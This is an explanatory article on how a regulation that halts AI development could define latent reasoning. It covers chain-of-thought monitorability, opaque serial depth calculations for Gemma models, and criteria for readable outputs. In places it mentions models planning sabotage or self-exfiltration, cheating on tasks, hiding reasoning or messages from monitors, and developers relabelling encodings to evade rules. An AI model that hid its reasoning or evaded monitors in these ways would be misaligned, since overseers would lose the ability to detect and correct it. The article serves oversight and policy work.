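# How to define latent reasoning for a rule that halts AI development

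## What is latent reasoning, and why does a stopping rule need a definition of it?

Latent reasoning is extended reasoning that a language model carries out in its internal numbers rather than in readable text. Language models in wide use today do most of their long reasoning in a chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate steps they write out before answering a hard question. People or other programs can check that text for signs of trouble. Researchers have also built models that reason further without writing anything down, and some writers on AI safety want regulation to keep such models out of use. One possible form of regulation is a stopping rule, which halts training or deployment when a stated condition holds. That condition is hard to define for latent reasoning because every language model does unreadable computation before each word it writes. The rule therefore needs a definition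 that separates this ordinary computation from the latent reasoning it forbids.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all leading systems use a design called the transformer, in which each layer mixes information from earlier positions into every position in the text, a step called attention, and then transforms the result. The output of the top layer at the last position gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass, and in an ordinary language model it yields one new token.

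The software then adds the new token to the text and runs the model again. To avoid recomputing everything, it keeps at each layer the numbers that later tokens will need from earlier ones. This store is called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" that attention uses. A model halfway through a long answer therefore has two records of its work, the text and the cache, which is far larger and which people can't read directly.

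The cache carries information forward from earlier tokens, but a model can't reason in it indefinitely, because the cache can't carry information from a higher layer back to a lower one. When layer 30 processes a new token, it can read what earlier positions fed into layer 30, and it passes its result up to layer 31. The output of layer 60 can reach layer 5 only through the token the model writes, which enters again at the bottom layer.

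### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, based a safety argument on this fact about wiring. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, and much of the later debate starts from their reasoning.

Severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's servers, probably require planning, and planning requires working memory, where intermediate results can be stored for later steps to build on. In a transformer, each step that depends on an earlier one must happen in a higher layer, unless the earlier result is carried forward in a written token. Suppose a model has 100 layers and a problem takes 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before and uses at least one layer. The model can complete at most 100 of these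 steps in a row through its layers and cache, so it has to break the work into at least ten stretches and carry its results across at least nine written tokens. In practice it would need many more tokens, because each one holds so little information. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes the written token as a bottleneck at which the model must compress its high-dimensional internal state into a single entry from a fixed vocabulary.

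So far the argument shows that the information goes through the text, but not that people can understand it, since a model could use familiar words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues argue that people can understand it by default, because a language model first learns to predict human writing and tends to keep using words roughly as people do. They call the combined claim the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand that chain of thought.

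Long reasoning must pass through tokens because of how the models are designed. The claim that people can read those tokens is less secure, because it depends on present training methods and already has exceptions. Schulz points to evaluations of OpenAI's o3 model in which the chain of thought used odd terms in non-standard ways, something like a dialect. Most of the threats that Korbak and colleagues list affect readability. Heavy reinforcement learning can pull the text away from plain English, and training that rewards a chain of thought for looking good can make it a worse record of how the model reached its answer. New architectures could remove the need for tokens. If a model can reason at length in its internal vectors, the information need not pass through text, and it no longer matters how readable the text is.

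Korbak and colleagues do not claim that a readable chain of thought makes a model safe. They distinguish between necessity, when a task is too long for a model's layers alone and it has to write out its reasoning, and propensity, when it tends to do so on easier tasks anyway. Monitors have caught models writing that they were about to cheat on a task, but nobody knows how much of this writing was necessary, and a model could lose the propensity to do the rest. Some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. Even on a hard task, the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, with the rest done in the layers. All of these problems get worse as models become able to do more within one forward pass.

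### The word "neuralese"

Latent reasoning is informally called "neuralese". According to *Neuralese Recurrence* (Langtree, 2026), an explainer on the website Disabled World, the word first described numeric messages that cooperating AI agents had invented to communicate, which researchers had to build a translator to read. Schulz gives the narrower sense now common in technical writing, which is feeding a model's high-dimensional internal activations directly back into its earlier layers. This would keep information that is lost when the model outputs a token. It would also let training adjust the whole chain of reasoning at once, because the correction signal could flow back through every step, whereas it cannot flow back through the choice of a discrete token.

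Journalists use the word "neuralese" more loosely. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, applies it to any reasoning that a model does "in its head" and that humans cannot reliably follow. A commenter in the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* pointed out that the word covers two separate problems. One is a chain of thought that is still text but that training has made unreadable. The other is an architecture in which the length of hidden reasoning has no fixed limit. The commenter thought the architectural problem was less likely to arise, at perhaps 25%, but more dangerous if it did, and easier to legislate against because it has a precise mathematical description. Another participant doubted that anybody could write binding and consistent rules around terms as vague as "neuralese".

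### Why "no hidden computation" cannot be the rule

The simplest rule, a ban on any reasoning that people cannot read, would forbid every existing language model, because models compute each token using vectors that people cannot read. They do this even when they give a short factual answer or write a legible chain of thought.

Exempting computation that is too slight to count as reasoning would not help, because there is no natural point at which computation becomes reasoning. Schulz cites an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which models did better when they could produce a run of meaningless filler tokens before answering. Each extra position gave the model more room to compute in parallel. Ordinary models thus do some reasoning that never appears in their text. They do more of it as they gain layers.

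A rule can address the risk without banning all latent reasoning. Schulz proposes arguing that a model is safe because tests show it cannot do serious damage without its chain of thought, and a monitor catches dangerous plans that do appear there. This argument still holds if the model does some hidden reasoning, as long as that reasoning is too weak to do such damage. A rule therefore has to limit how much reasoning a model can do between one readable point and the next. One candidate measure is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that passes through no readable bottleneck.

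### The parts of a stopping rule

A stopping rule has to specify what it measures, where the threshold lies, which systems it covers and what must stop. For example, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes a treaty, based on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that would ban large-scale AI training and be overseen by an international body. The treaty would measure the scale of training, regardless of how a model reasons, and would stop the training itself.

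For latent reasoning, each part is difficult to specify. The rule could measure the architecture, the readability of the text, the training method, or what the model can do when it must answer without a chain of thought. These measures can give different results for the same model. The threshold has to be a matter of degree, for the reasons above. Coverage is hard to define because developers often run a model as one component of a larger system. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that has formalised opaque serial depth, counts an agent with stored memories, or a swarm of communicating agents, as a single AI system, but excludes the people and outside computers it interacts with. Coverage also needs a lower limit on size, or the rule would stop the small academic experiments that help people learn how latent reasoning works.

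The rule could halt the public release of one model, its use inside the company, its training run, or frontier development across the whole industry. The more serious the consequence, the better the definition has to be, because a company that must abandon a training run over a doubtful figure will contest every term in the rule, while one that only has to report the figure loses little if it is wrong. The drafters also must specify what would lift the halt, such as a return to the earlier architecture or proof that overseers can now interpret the new one.

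### What a good definition would have to do

Five qualities matter most in a definition. Officials should be able to apply it before training, and outsiders should be able to check whether a system meets it. It should cover dangerous designs, exclude harmless ones, and be hard for developers to evade by relabelling their work.

The discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* contains the best case for deciding before training. The opening post proposes that laboratories agree to use a model internally only if it cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even when testers draw out its full ability. The monitor may use any interpretability technique that the laboratory uses in practice. A developer whose model fails the test can improve its monitoring or undo whatever made the model harder to read. One respondent objected that the test comes too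 late. By then many people have put months into a model they have strong incentives to ship, they will argue over whether the test was fair, and nobody will want to pay for a second training run. The respondent preferred a commitment not to train such architectures at all, possibly alongside the test. The reply was that it is easier to remove a design from the next model once there is evidence that it did harm than to forbid it on suspicion. That holds if the evidence arrives promptly. The respondent thought it might not, because a new architecture could speed up the growth of hidden ability over several generations without any visible jump in the first, and by then a company might have invested too much to turn back. For a rule meant to halt development, applying early seems more important than waiting for evidence, though the rule then depends on a prediction.

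A definition tracks the danger if it gives worse scores to models that can plan more harm where people cannot see it. This aim conflicts with applying the definition early. Redwood Research points out that officials could work out its depth measure before training begins, from the architecture, the training recipe and the intended use. But the measure ignores later training choices that can make a chain of thought much more or less legible.

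The obvious way around any rule that refers to text is to relabel something else as text. A developer could take a model that reasons in vectors, encode each vector as a string of ordinary words, and decode the string at the next step. The output would look like language but work as a private code. Redwood Research included a clause in its definition to exclude this.

A strict definition can also be too broad. By Redwood Research's measure, an ordinary model's hidden depth rises slightly when it reads a longer document, so a rule that allowed no increase would penalise long prompts. Some training that shapes the chain of thought may also make a model safer on balance, a possibility Korbak and colleagues leave open.

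Outside checking is the least developed of the five. In September 2026, the press reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran some of its layers repeatedly. According to Hashim, the company's chief scientist responded that the model's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The forum explainer *What is neuralese?* objected that nobody outside OpenAI had direct evidence for such a claim. If a rule used a threshold that only the developer could measure, the developer would decide whether it had been crossed.

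### Who has proposed what

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published proposal to halt AI development because models have begun to reason latently, though the search was limited and could have missed one. Existing measures are mostly advice, disclosure and voluntary commitments.

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to evaluate a model's monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect or predict its behaviour from its chain of thought. They also ask developers to publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to train or deploy the model. They would let a developer proceed with an unmonitorable architecture if it documents the decision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, goes a little further by advising developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, "all else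 equal", until interpretability methods offer similar insight. But it says other considerations may override its recommendations, so a company could follow it fully and still build a latent reasoner.

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain why advice may not be enough. If reasoning outside human language gives comparable performance at lower cost, each developer will fear losing to a rival that adopts it, even if they would all prefer that nobody did. They call the cost of keeping reasoning readable the "monitorability tax". Whether voluntary agreements are enough, or domestic policy or an international agreement is needed, depends on how large this tax is relative to the benefit to society. They urge governments to develop verification methods now, before any such policy exists.

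Other proposals focus on disclosure. Redwood Research (2026) separately proposes that companies regularly report how far their architectures allow latent reasoning, with outside verification. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators, which cover how natural and faithful the chain-of-thought text is and how much monitoring it allows. An audit in the paper found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

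Some proposals are firmer, but they lack detail or have a trigger other than latent reasoning. *What is neuralese?* calls for regulation "with teeth" against latent reasoning but does not draft any. The sabotage test in the forum discussion would block the use of a particular model, and even its proposer suggested starting with a joint statement. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested an international speed limit, but it would target AI that improves itself.

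OpenAI has come closest to tying the pace of development to readability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the company proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability, and that the criteria for passing the first level focus on monitorability. Its president, Greg Brockman, has said that chain-of-thought monitoring may weaken as models do more computation without showing it, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. But the plan's requirements are triggered by capability, which OpenAI would measure mainly by how well a model predicts text. Latent reasoning would count against a developer only once its model reached the threshold, and OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

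## How can the computation between readable tokens be measured?

A rule that limits how far a model can reason between one readable token and the next needs a unit for measuring that reasoning. Researchers at Google DeepMind and at Redwood Research chose circuit depth, a measure from theoretical computer science that counts the elementary operations that have to happen one after another. The number of layers seems a more obvious choice, since developers of open models publish it.

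### Why counting layers is not enough

The word "layer" has no fixed meaning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), the Google DeepMind paper that defined the measure, raises two questions about how to count layers. The first is whether a normalisation step, which rescales a vector to a standard size, is a separate layer or part of its neighbour. The second is whether an attention layer should count for more than a simple linear layer, since it takes more sequential steps.

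Convention settles what counts as a layer in models with the same architecture. But under a rule based on layer count, a developer could halve the count by describing each pair of layers as one block, without changing what the model computes. A new architecture might have no obvious layers.

### Circuit depth

A circuit here is a diagram of a calculation broken into elementary operations. Each operation, or gate, takes one or two numbers and passes its result along wires to later gates, and the wires never loop back. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Ten thousand additions done in parallel increase the depth by 1, while ten additions that each use the previous result increase it by 10. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would be roughly the time the calculation took.

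Different circuits can compute the same function. A program that adds eight numbers one after another needs seven steps. If it adds four pairs at once, then adds the four sums in pairs, then adds the last two sums, it needs three. Complexity theorists define a function's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it, so the sum of eight numbers has depth 3 however the program is written. The same applies to whole architectures. Mamba carries a hidden state from each token to the next and usually runs one token at a time, but Redwood Research points out that a mathematically equivalent parallel calculation is much shallower. By its measure, Mamba is therefore only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

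Depth is a suitable measure for concerns about hidden planning because it counts only sequential steps and ignores parallel work, which transformers do in vast amounts. Complexity theorists widely believe, though they have not proved, that very shallow circuits of reasonable size cannot solve some problems that ordinary computers solve in reasonable time. One such problem is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions whose effects unfold over several steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this to suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one forward pass. However, these results describe how depth must grow as problems get larger, so a regulator cannot use them to work out what depth a model would need to plan a particular act of sabotage.

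### The definition of opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first define the depth of a single network and then extend the definition to a model that writes many tokens. They allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger, where the grouping of a long series of inputs makes no difference. The other applies to a single number any function made of smooth pieces, which covers exponentials and the simple bends that neural networks use between layers. All numbers have the same fixed precision. For a network with S parameters that computes a function f, the definition is then:

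The depth of a function f, written Depth(f), is the length of the longest path in a circuit that computes f, minimized over all such circuits of size polynomial in S.

"Polynomial in S" means that the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters, such as its square or cube. This limit excludes lookup tables. A table that lists the output for every possible input can replace any function. For n input numbers, a circuit for such a table needs a depth of only about n, but its size grows exponentially with n. Without the limit, a model that reasoned privately for a very long time could count as shallow, because a table could in principle hold all its answers.

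The limit hardly matters for present transformers. The number of inputs is the context length (how many tokens the model can take in at once) multiplied by the width (how many numbers represent each token). For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest Google model in the study, that is 32,768 × 1,152, or about 38 million. A lookup table that deep would be thousands of times deeper than the network. The table becomes a loophole only for an architecture whose hidden computation runs longer than its input.

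The second part of the definition covers text that a model writes and reads back. Each time the model reads back a token, the output wires of one forward pass connect to the input wires of the next, so an entire answer forms one large circuit. The prompt and the final answer always count as readable points in this circuit, and which intermediate outputs also count is a separate question. From each readable point, the analyst traces the computation back until every path reaches another readable point, then takes the depth of the function in between. Opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths.

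In an ordinary language model whose written tokens all count as readable, each stretch between readable points is a single forward pass. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens therefore has no more opaque serial depth than one token written at the same context length. The depth is greatest at the last token, because attention then sums over the longest text. If the written tokens did not count as readable, the 10,000 passes would form one stretch about 10,000 times as deep.

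### How to calculate a bound

Nobody can search through every possible circuit, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the function's depth. A network's own program is nearly such a circuit. The only obstacle is that some of its operations take in many numbers at once, and we have to break those down into gates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this with a depth-first search, which follows each path through the network to its end before it tries the next. The search begins at a readable point and stops when it reaches another. At each operation, it adds the operation's depth to that of the deepest path connected to it. Rearranging numbers has a depth of 0 because it only changes the wiring, and an operation on each number separately has a depth of 1. Summing n numbers has a depth of log2 n, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs, as in the example of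 eight. The depth is 11 for 1,152 numbers and 20 for a million.

The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Every neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. The hidden neurons then apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

- The first hidden layer has only one input to multiply, so it costs 1 for the multiplication and 1 for ReLU, a total of 2.
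- The second hidden layer costs 1 for the multiplications, 2 for the sum of four products and 1 for ReLU, a total of 4.
- The output costs 1 for the multiplications and 2 for the sum, a total of 3.

These add up to 9, which is the depth of one particular circuit. The minimum depth under the definition is 1. The network has a single input, so its output is a function of one number, made up of straight-line pieces, and the definition allows any such function as one gate. Real language models have too many inputs to be reduced to one gate this way, but the example shows that a calculation done in good faith can give a depth far above the minimum in the definition.

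### Bounds for the Gemma 3 models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same accounting to the four Gemma 3 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, drafted the calculations from the published code, and the researchers checked them by hand.

The 1B model has 26 layers. Attention covers only the last 512 tokens in 22 of them and the whole context in the other four. Each of the 22 layers adds 169 to the total: 71 for attention, 28 for the feed-forward part (which transforms each token's vector separately), 2 for adding the results back to the running vector, and 68 for four normalisation steps. Each normalisation step counts for 17 because it sums over 1,152 numbers and then performs six further operations. A layer that attends to all 32,768 tokens sums over the context twice, which raises its figure to 181. Turning the input token into a vector and the final vector into a score for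 each possible next token adds 48, so the total is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates such bounds automatically. It reads the list of low-level operations that JAX, Google's software library for neural networks, produces from a model's code. About 75 types of operation cover Gemma 3. A new architecture may need others, and somebody has to write the formula for each of those by hand.

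| Model | Layers | Context length in tokens | Bound by hand | Bound from the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 32,768 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | about 128,000 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | about 128,000 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | about 128,000 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The calculator's figures are about 28% higher than the hand calculations because it measures the circuit as the programmer wrote it and misses simplifications. A common case is adding a constant to a weighted sum. For six inputs, the calculator counts 1 step for the multiplications, 3 for the sum and 1 for the constant. A person would notice that the constant can be a seventh term in the sum, which still takes 3 steps, so the total is 4 steps instead of 5.

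In return, the calculator takes seconds where a careful hand calculation can take hours, and it needs only the architecture, not a trained model.

Within this family, the hand-calculated depth per layer stays between 173 and 188, so counting layers would have ranked the models in the same order. Redwood Research likewise found a strong correlation between circuit depth and layer count across open models. Circuit depth is worth the extra work of calculating for designs where the two measures diverge. Context length has very little effect on depth. Each doubling adds 8 for the 1B model and 20 for the 27B model.

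### Are mixture-of-experts models shallower?

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits the feed-forward part of a layer into many separate networks and sends each token to only a few of them. This gives the model more parameters without a matching increase in computation per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their calculator on a mixture-of-experts model with about 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of which are active for each token. They calculated a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary or "dense" model. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are likely to have lower depth than dense models.

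The two models also differ in layer count and context length, which matter more. The mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and the calculation used a context of 512 tokens, whereas Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and a context of about 128,000. Depth per layer is 146 in the mixture-of-experts model and 235 in Gemma. If depth grows with context in the mixture-of-experts model as it does in Gemma's full-context layers, a version with 48 layers and a comparable context would have a depth of roughly 7,800. Some of the remaining gap probably reflects the mixture-of-experts model's smaller width and Gemma's extra normalisation steps, which account for 50 of the 179 units of depth in a typical layer of the 12B model and may be absent from a plainer design. A developer may well choose fewer layers when experts supply the extra capacity, but the lower depth would then come from the reduction in layers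 rather than from the experts themselves.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same calculator to two models of the next generation and got the opposite ranking. At a context of 256,000 tokens, the mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, had a measured serial depth of 21,235, and the dense Gemma 4 31B had 13,750. This ranking is also misleading, because the calculator counts sorting steps that add no real serial depth. For efficiency, the mixture-of-experts code sorts the tokens by expert before processing them and restores their order afterwards, and Engels and colleagues explain that these steps cancel out. Neither comparison shows whether experts make a model deeper or shallower.

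### A version with fixed limits

Redwood Research rewrote the definition so that it gives a definite number for a single model. Under its version, a computation has NLS depth at most D if a circuit with at most 10^26 gates can represent it and every opaque path in that circuit has length at most D. An opaque path is one that passes through no readable point. Each gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and the model's weights count as constants built into the gates.

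The numerical size limit is needed because a polynomial limit can't constrain a single model. A polynomial limit describes how circuits may grow across a family of ever larger networks, and any number of gates in one particular model lies within some polynomial. The figure of 10^26 is somewhat arbitrary, and Redwood Research estimates that it is about a million times larger than present frontier models need. Redwood doubts that so loose a limit does any harm, since complexity theorists think there is probably no good general way to make a circuit shallower by making it moderately larger.

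Redwood Research also allows the circuit to round differently from the model or add numbers in another order, as long as the model's outputs do not materially change. It does not count a shallower model trained to reach the same benchmark scores.

These looser gates allow much tighter bounds. Redwood Research recalculated Gemma 3 1B using three kinds of saving:

- Gemma's internal values take up 16 bits each, so two of them fit into one 32-bit value, and the first round of a sum can combine four numbers instead of two.
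- Consecutive operations on the same pair of values merge into one gate, so multiplying two inputs by their weights, adding the products and applying ReLU costs 1 in total.
- Much of the work of normalisation can run alongside the calculation that follows it.

At the start of a layer, for example, the earlier hand calculation gave 17 for normalising the vector and another 12 for then multiplying it by the attention weights, or 29 in total. Redwood Research counts 10 for both together and applies the remaining scaling factor a few gates later. The total for a short-range layer falls from 169 to 73, and the total for a full-context layer falls from 181 to 79. Producing the final token adds 32, so the bound for 22 short-range layers and 4 full-context layers is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32, or 1,954.

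### A reference model

For an ordinary transformer whose layers all attend to the whole context, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log2 width⌉ + ⌈log2 context⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. In each layer, four of the long sums have a number of terms that grows with the model's width, and one runs over the context. The constant 17 is made up of 7 for a sum over about 128 terms inside attention, 2 for the feed-forward part, which is typically four times as wide as the rest of the model, and 8 for smaller operations. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, about 1% above the detailed bound.

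A convenient reference model has 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. It does not correspond to any particular product. Since 8,192 is 2 to the power 13 and 131,072 is 2 to the power 17, the calculation is:

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

Doubling the number of layers doubles this depth to 10,320. Doubling the width raises it only to 5,400, and doubling the context raises it to 5,220. A developer can therefore make an ordinary transformer much wider, or let it read much longer documents, without adding much depth. Repeating the layers several times before each token would add much more.

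Most of the 86 units of depth in each layer come from adding up long lists of numbers, and a single useful inference may take a whole layer or more. A depth of 5,160 therefore does not mean that the model can take 5,160 steps of reasoning between tokens. Depth is more useful for comparing designs than for counting reasoning steps.

### Why a threshold needs a fixed method

Gemma 3 1B has three published upper bounds: 5,728 from the calculator, 4,490 by hand, and 1,954 under the looser gate rules. All three are correct, but a limit of 3,000 would permit the model if the last bound were used and forbid it if either of the others were.

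A developer could exploit the difference. Suppose a regulator used the calculator's results to set the limit at 5,728, just high enough to allow Gemma 3 1B. If the rule let developers choose their own method, a developer could use the savings above to build a model with about 77 similar layers, instead of the 26 the regulator intended, and still comply.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) concerns reporting and does not call for a halt, but it offers a remedy that would also suit a binding rule. A company would publish its method for measuring depth, apply the same method to models whose architecture is public, and report its own model's depth as a multiple of the depth of one of those models. It would also have to apply any simplification it used for its own model to the public one.

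The Gemma figures suggest that this works well for models of similar design. The 27B model is 2.60 times as deep as the 1B model according to the hand calculation, and 2.59 times according to the calculator. The approximate formula gives 2.7, even though its estimate of the 27B model's depth, 5,332, is less than half of either published bound.

Multiples are less reliable when the models being compared have different designs. The sorting step in Gemma 4 inflates the calculator's figure for the mixture-of-experts model but not for the dense one, so dividing one figure by the other does not remove the error. The architecture of the public model used for comparison must also be published. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-4 has the form of a multiple, but outsiders cannot turn it into a number because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture.

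The rule would also need to specify the context length. Redwood Research prefers to use the maximum depth a model reaches in practice, but also considers evaluating every model at one million tokens. Using one million tokens would raise the reference model's depth from 5,160 to 5,340, a small change for an ordinary transformer. The choice would matter far more for a model that carries hidden state from token to token, because its depth can grow in proportion to the context length.

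### What a developer can show and an inspector cannot

The definition uses the shallowest circuit, so it is much easier to prove that a model is within a depth limit than that it exceeds one. A developer who wants to show that a model's depth is at most 6,000 only has to produce one suitable circuit, and anyone who has it can measure its longest path. To show that the depth exceeds 6,000, an inspector has to prove that every circuit within the size limit is deeper than that, and a failed search for a shallower one is not proof.

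Simple arguments give only a weak lower bound on depth. Each gate takes at most two values, so a circuit of depth 3 can depend on at most eight inputs, and one of depth 15 on at most 32,768. If Gemma 3 1B's next token can depend on every token in a full context, the computation that produces it must have a depth of at least 15. The best published upper bound is 1,954. Nobody has a general technique for closing a gap that large, and much of what theorists believe about the limits of shallow circuits rests on unproved conjectures.

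A workable rule would therefore put the burden of proof on the developer, by forbidding training until the developer had submitted a circuit with depth below the limit. If the authorities had to prove that a model's depth exceeded the limit before they could halt training, they would almost never succeed. A valid circuit gives an upper bound on the model's depth, so most mistakes would block training of models that are actually within the limit.

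Developers would have to deal with those mistakes. A harmless model could fail because its code sorts tokens, or because a trivial calculation repeats many times in sequence, as happens in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its developer would then have to find a better circuit or persuade the regulator to disregard that step.

The measure could also understate latent reasoning. A cleverly designed circuit might be shallow even though the model, as it runs, reasons through a long series of hidden steps. The size limit excludes lookup tables, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that there may be other tricks they have not thought of. For practical decisions, they suggest counting only circuits that experts judge natural or reasonable. That would bring back some of the discretion that a mathematical definition was supposed to remove.

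A rule could avoid much of this difficulty by regulating the result of a set procedure instead of the theoretical minimum. It would specify the calculator, the simplifications a developer may apply, and the context length. Both sides could then run the same procedure on the same code and get the same number, so the inspector would no longer have to prove anything about all possible circuits. Officials would have to extend the list of simplifications as new architectures appeared, and each addition could move some models across the limit.

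## Which intermediate outputs count as readable?

The choice of readable points affects the depth figure far more than the method of calculation. The published bounds for Gemma 3 1B differ by a factor of about three depending on the method. When the 60-layer reference model writes 2,000 tokens before it answers, its depth is 5,160 if those tokens count as readable and about 10 million if they don't.

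A few readable words in an otherwise unreadable chain would not shorten the longest hidden path much. Each forward pass takes all the earlier tokens as input, so information can pass from one unreadable token to the next without going through the readable ones in between. If half of the 2,000 tokens were unreadable, the longest hidden path would still run through about 1,000 passes. A definition therefore has to cover practically every token a model can write.

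### Google DeepMind's two tests

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that nobody has a precise technical definition of interpretability. They suggest two ways to judge whether a node (a point in the circuit) is readable. One is to check whether people can answer questions about the computation by looking at the node. The other is to consider what training optimised it to do.

In the question test, researchers set a task involving a fact they already know, such as whether they added a hint to the prompt. A judge who sees only the node then tries to work out that fact. Ideally the judge is a person, but researchers usually use another language model because it is much faster. Tests of monitorability work this way. A wrong answer is hard to interpret because the node may never have contained the information.

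A stress test reduces this problem. Researchers choose tasks that a model can do well only by writing out its reasoning, so the relevant information has to be in the text. They then search for prompts that let the model succeed without the judge noticing what it is doing. In the studies that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, models struggled to do this. But transformers can in theory produce hidden messages that no monitor could detect, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a developer who trained a model to evade the judge would eventually succeed.

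The training test builds on the argument that a model trained to predict human writing will use words roughly as people do. A node passes if training directly pushed it to imitate human text or please human judges, and if other pressures on it were weak. By this standard, the most readable chain of thought comes from a model trained only to imitate text and follow instructions. A reasoning model's chain of thought ranks lower because reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, also shapes the text to be useful to the model. Ordinary activations, the numbers inside the layers, rank last because they are not trained to resemble language.

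Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that reinforcement learning still shapes the chain of thought less than the initial training on human text does, but that this could change if developers scale it up. Their training test ranks outputs by readability but doesn't set a limit on reinforcement learning. The question test could set a pass mark, but only once the model exists.

Even a node that passes shows only what information the model had at that point. If one intermediate output is "The answer is 8" and the next is "The answer is 7", a reader can tell that the model changed its guess but not why. An ordinary chain of thought usually gives the reasons too, because it imitates people explaining their reasoning.

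### Redwood Research's conditions

Redwood Research turned the training test into conditions that officials could check against a developer's plans. It calls a node that meets these conditions natural-language-rooted, or NL-rooted, and treats NL-rooted nodes as the readable points when it calculates NLS depth.

The node must have a natural-language initialisation, meaning it begins as the output of a model trained to imitate media people can understand. Despite the name, Redwood Research also accepts computer code, data files, images and audio. It also accepts text written by other NL-rooted models, so a developer can train a new model on an older one's chains of thought. The condition excludes the vectors that some text diffusion models, such as Google's DiffusionGemma, carry alongside their draft text, because training did not give those vectors a clear human meaning.

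The developer must also not expand the output space. Virtually every token must have acquired its meaning in the initial training. A developer may add control tokens with a fixed, understandable purpose, such as one that marks the end of a text, but may not add a vocabulary of invented tokens with no assigned meaning, as in abstract CoT, or replace tokens with continuous thoughts, as in Meta's COCONUT.

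Under a ban on reinterpretation, a token can stop counting as readable because of what the system does with it afterwards. The system must keep treating tokens as the kind of data they were at the start. Ordinary reinforcement learning is acceptable even if it changes how a model uses words, because it does not predictably turn them into an encoding of something else. Drawing several tokens at once and feeding the model the average of their vectors is not acceptable. Each token is ordinary text, but the model never encountered such averages in its initial training.

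Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about a similar method, which feeds the model a mixture of tokens weighted by their probabilities. They would still count the mixtures as readable because they consist of ordinary tokens and the model's training is unchanged. For a model that reasoned through 1,000 such mixtures, the depths under the two definitions would differ by a factor of about 1,000.

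The remaining condition forbids backpropagation through the tokens. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, works out how a small change in each internal number would reduce the error and passes that correction backwards, layer by layer. In an ordinary language model, the choice of a discrete token blocks this correction, and Redwood Research requires developers to keep it blocked. Reinforcement learning is still allowed because its correction starts at the token and goes back only into the forward pass that produced it.

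The condition is useful for media such as images, which people can read but which consist of continuous values that backpropagation can adjust. A model that generated images as it reasoned could learn to fill them with information unrelated to what they appear to show. Redwood Research thinks the ban on reinterpretation would already exclude such images, but lists backpropagation separately because it is an especially likely way for a representation to lose its human meaning.

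Officials could check all of this without reading any of the model's output. They would still need judgement for new architectures, especially to decide when a developer has changed the kind of data that tokens represent.

### Why text that encodes activations fails

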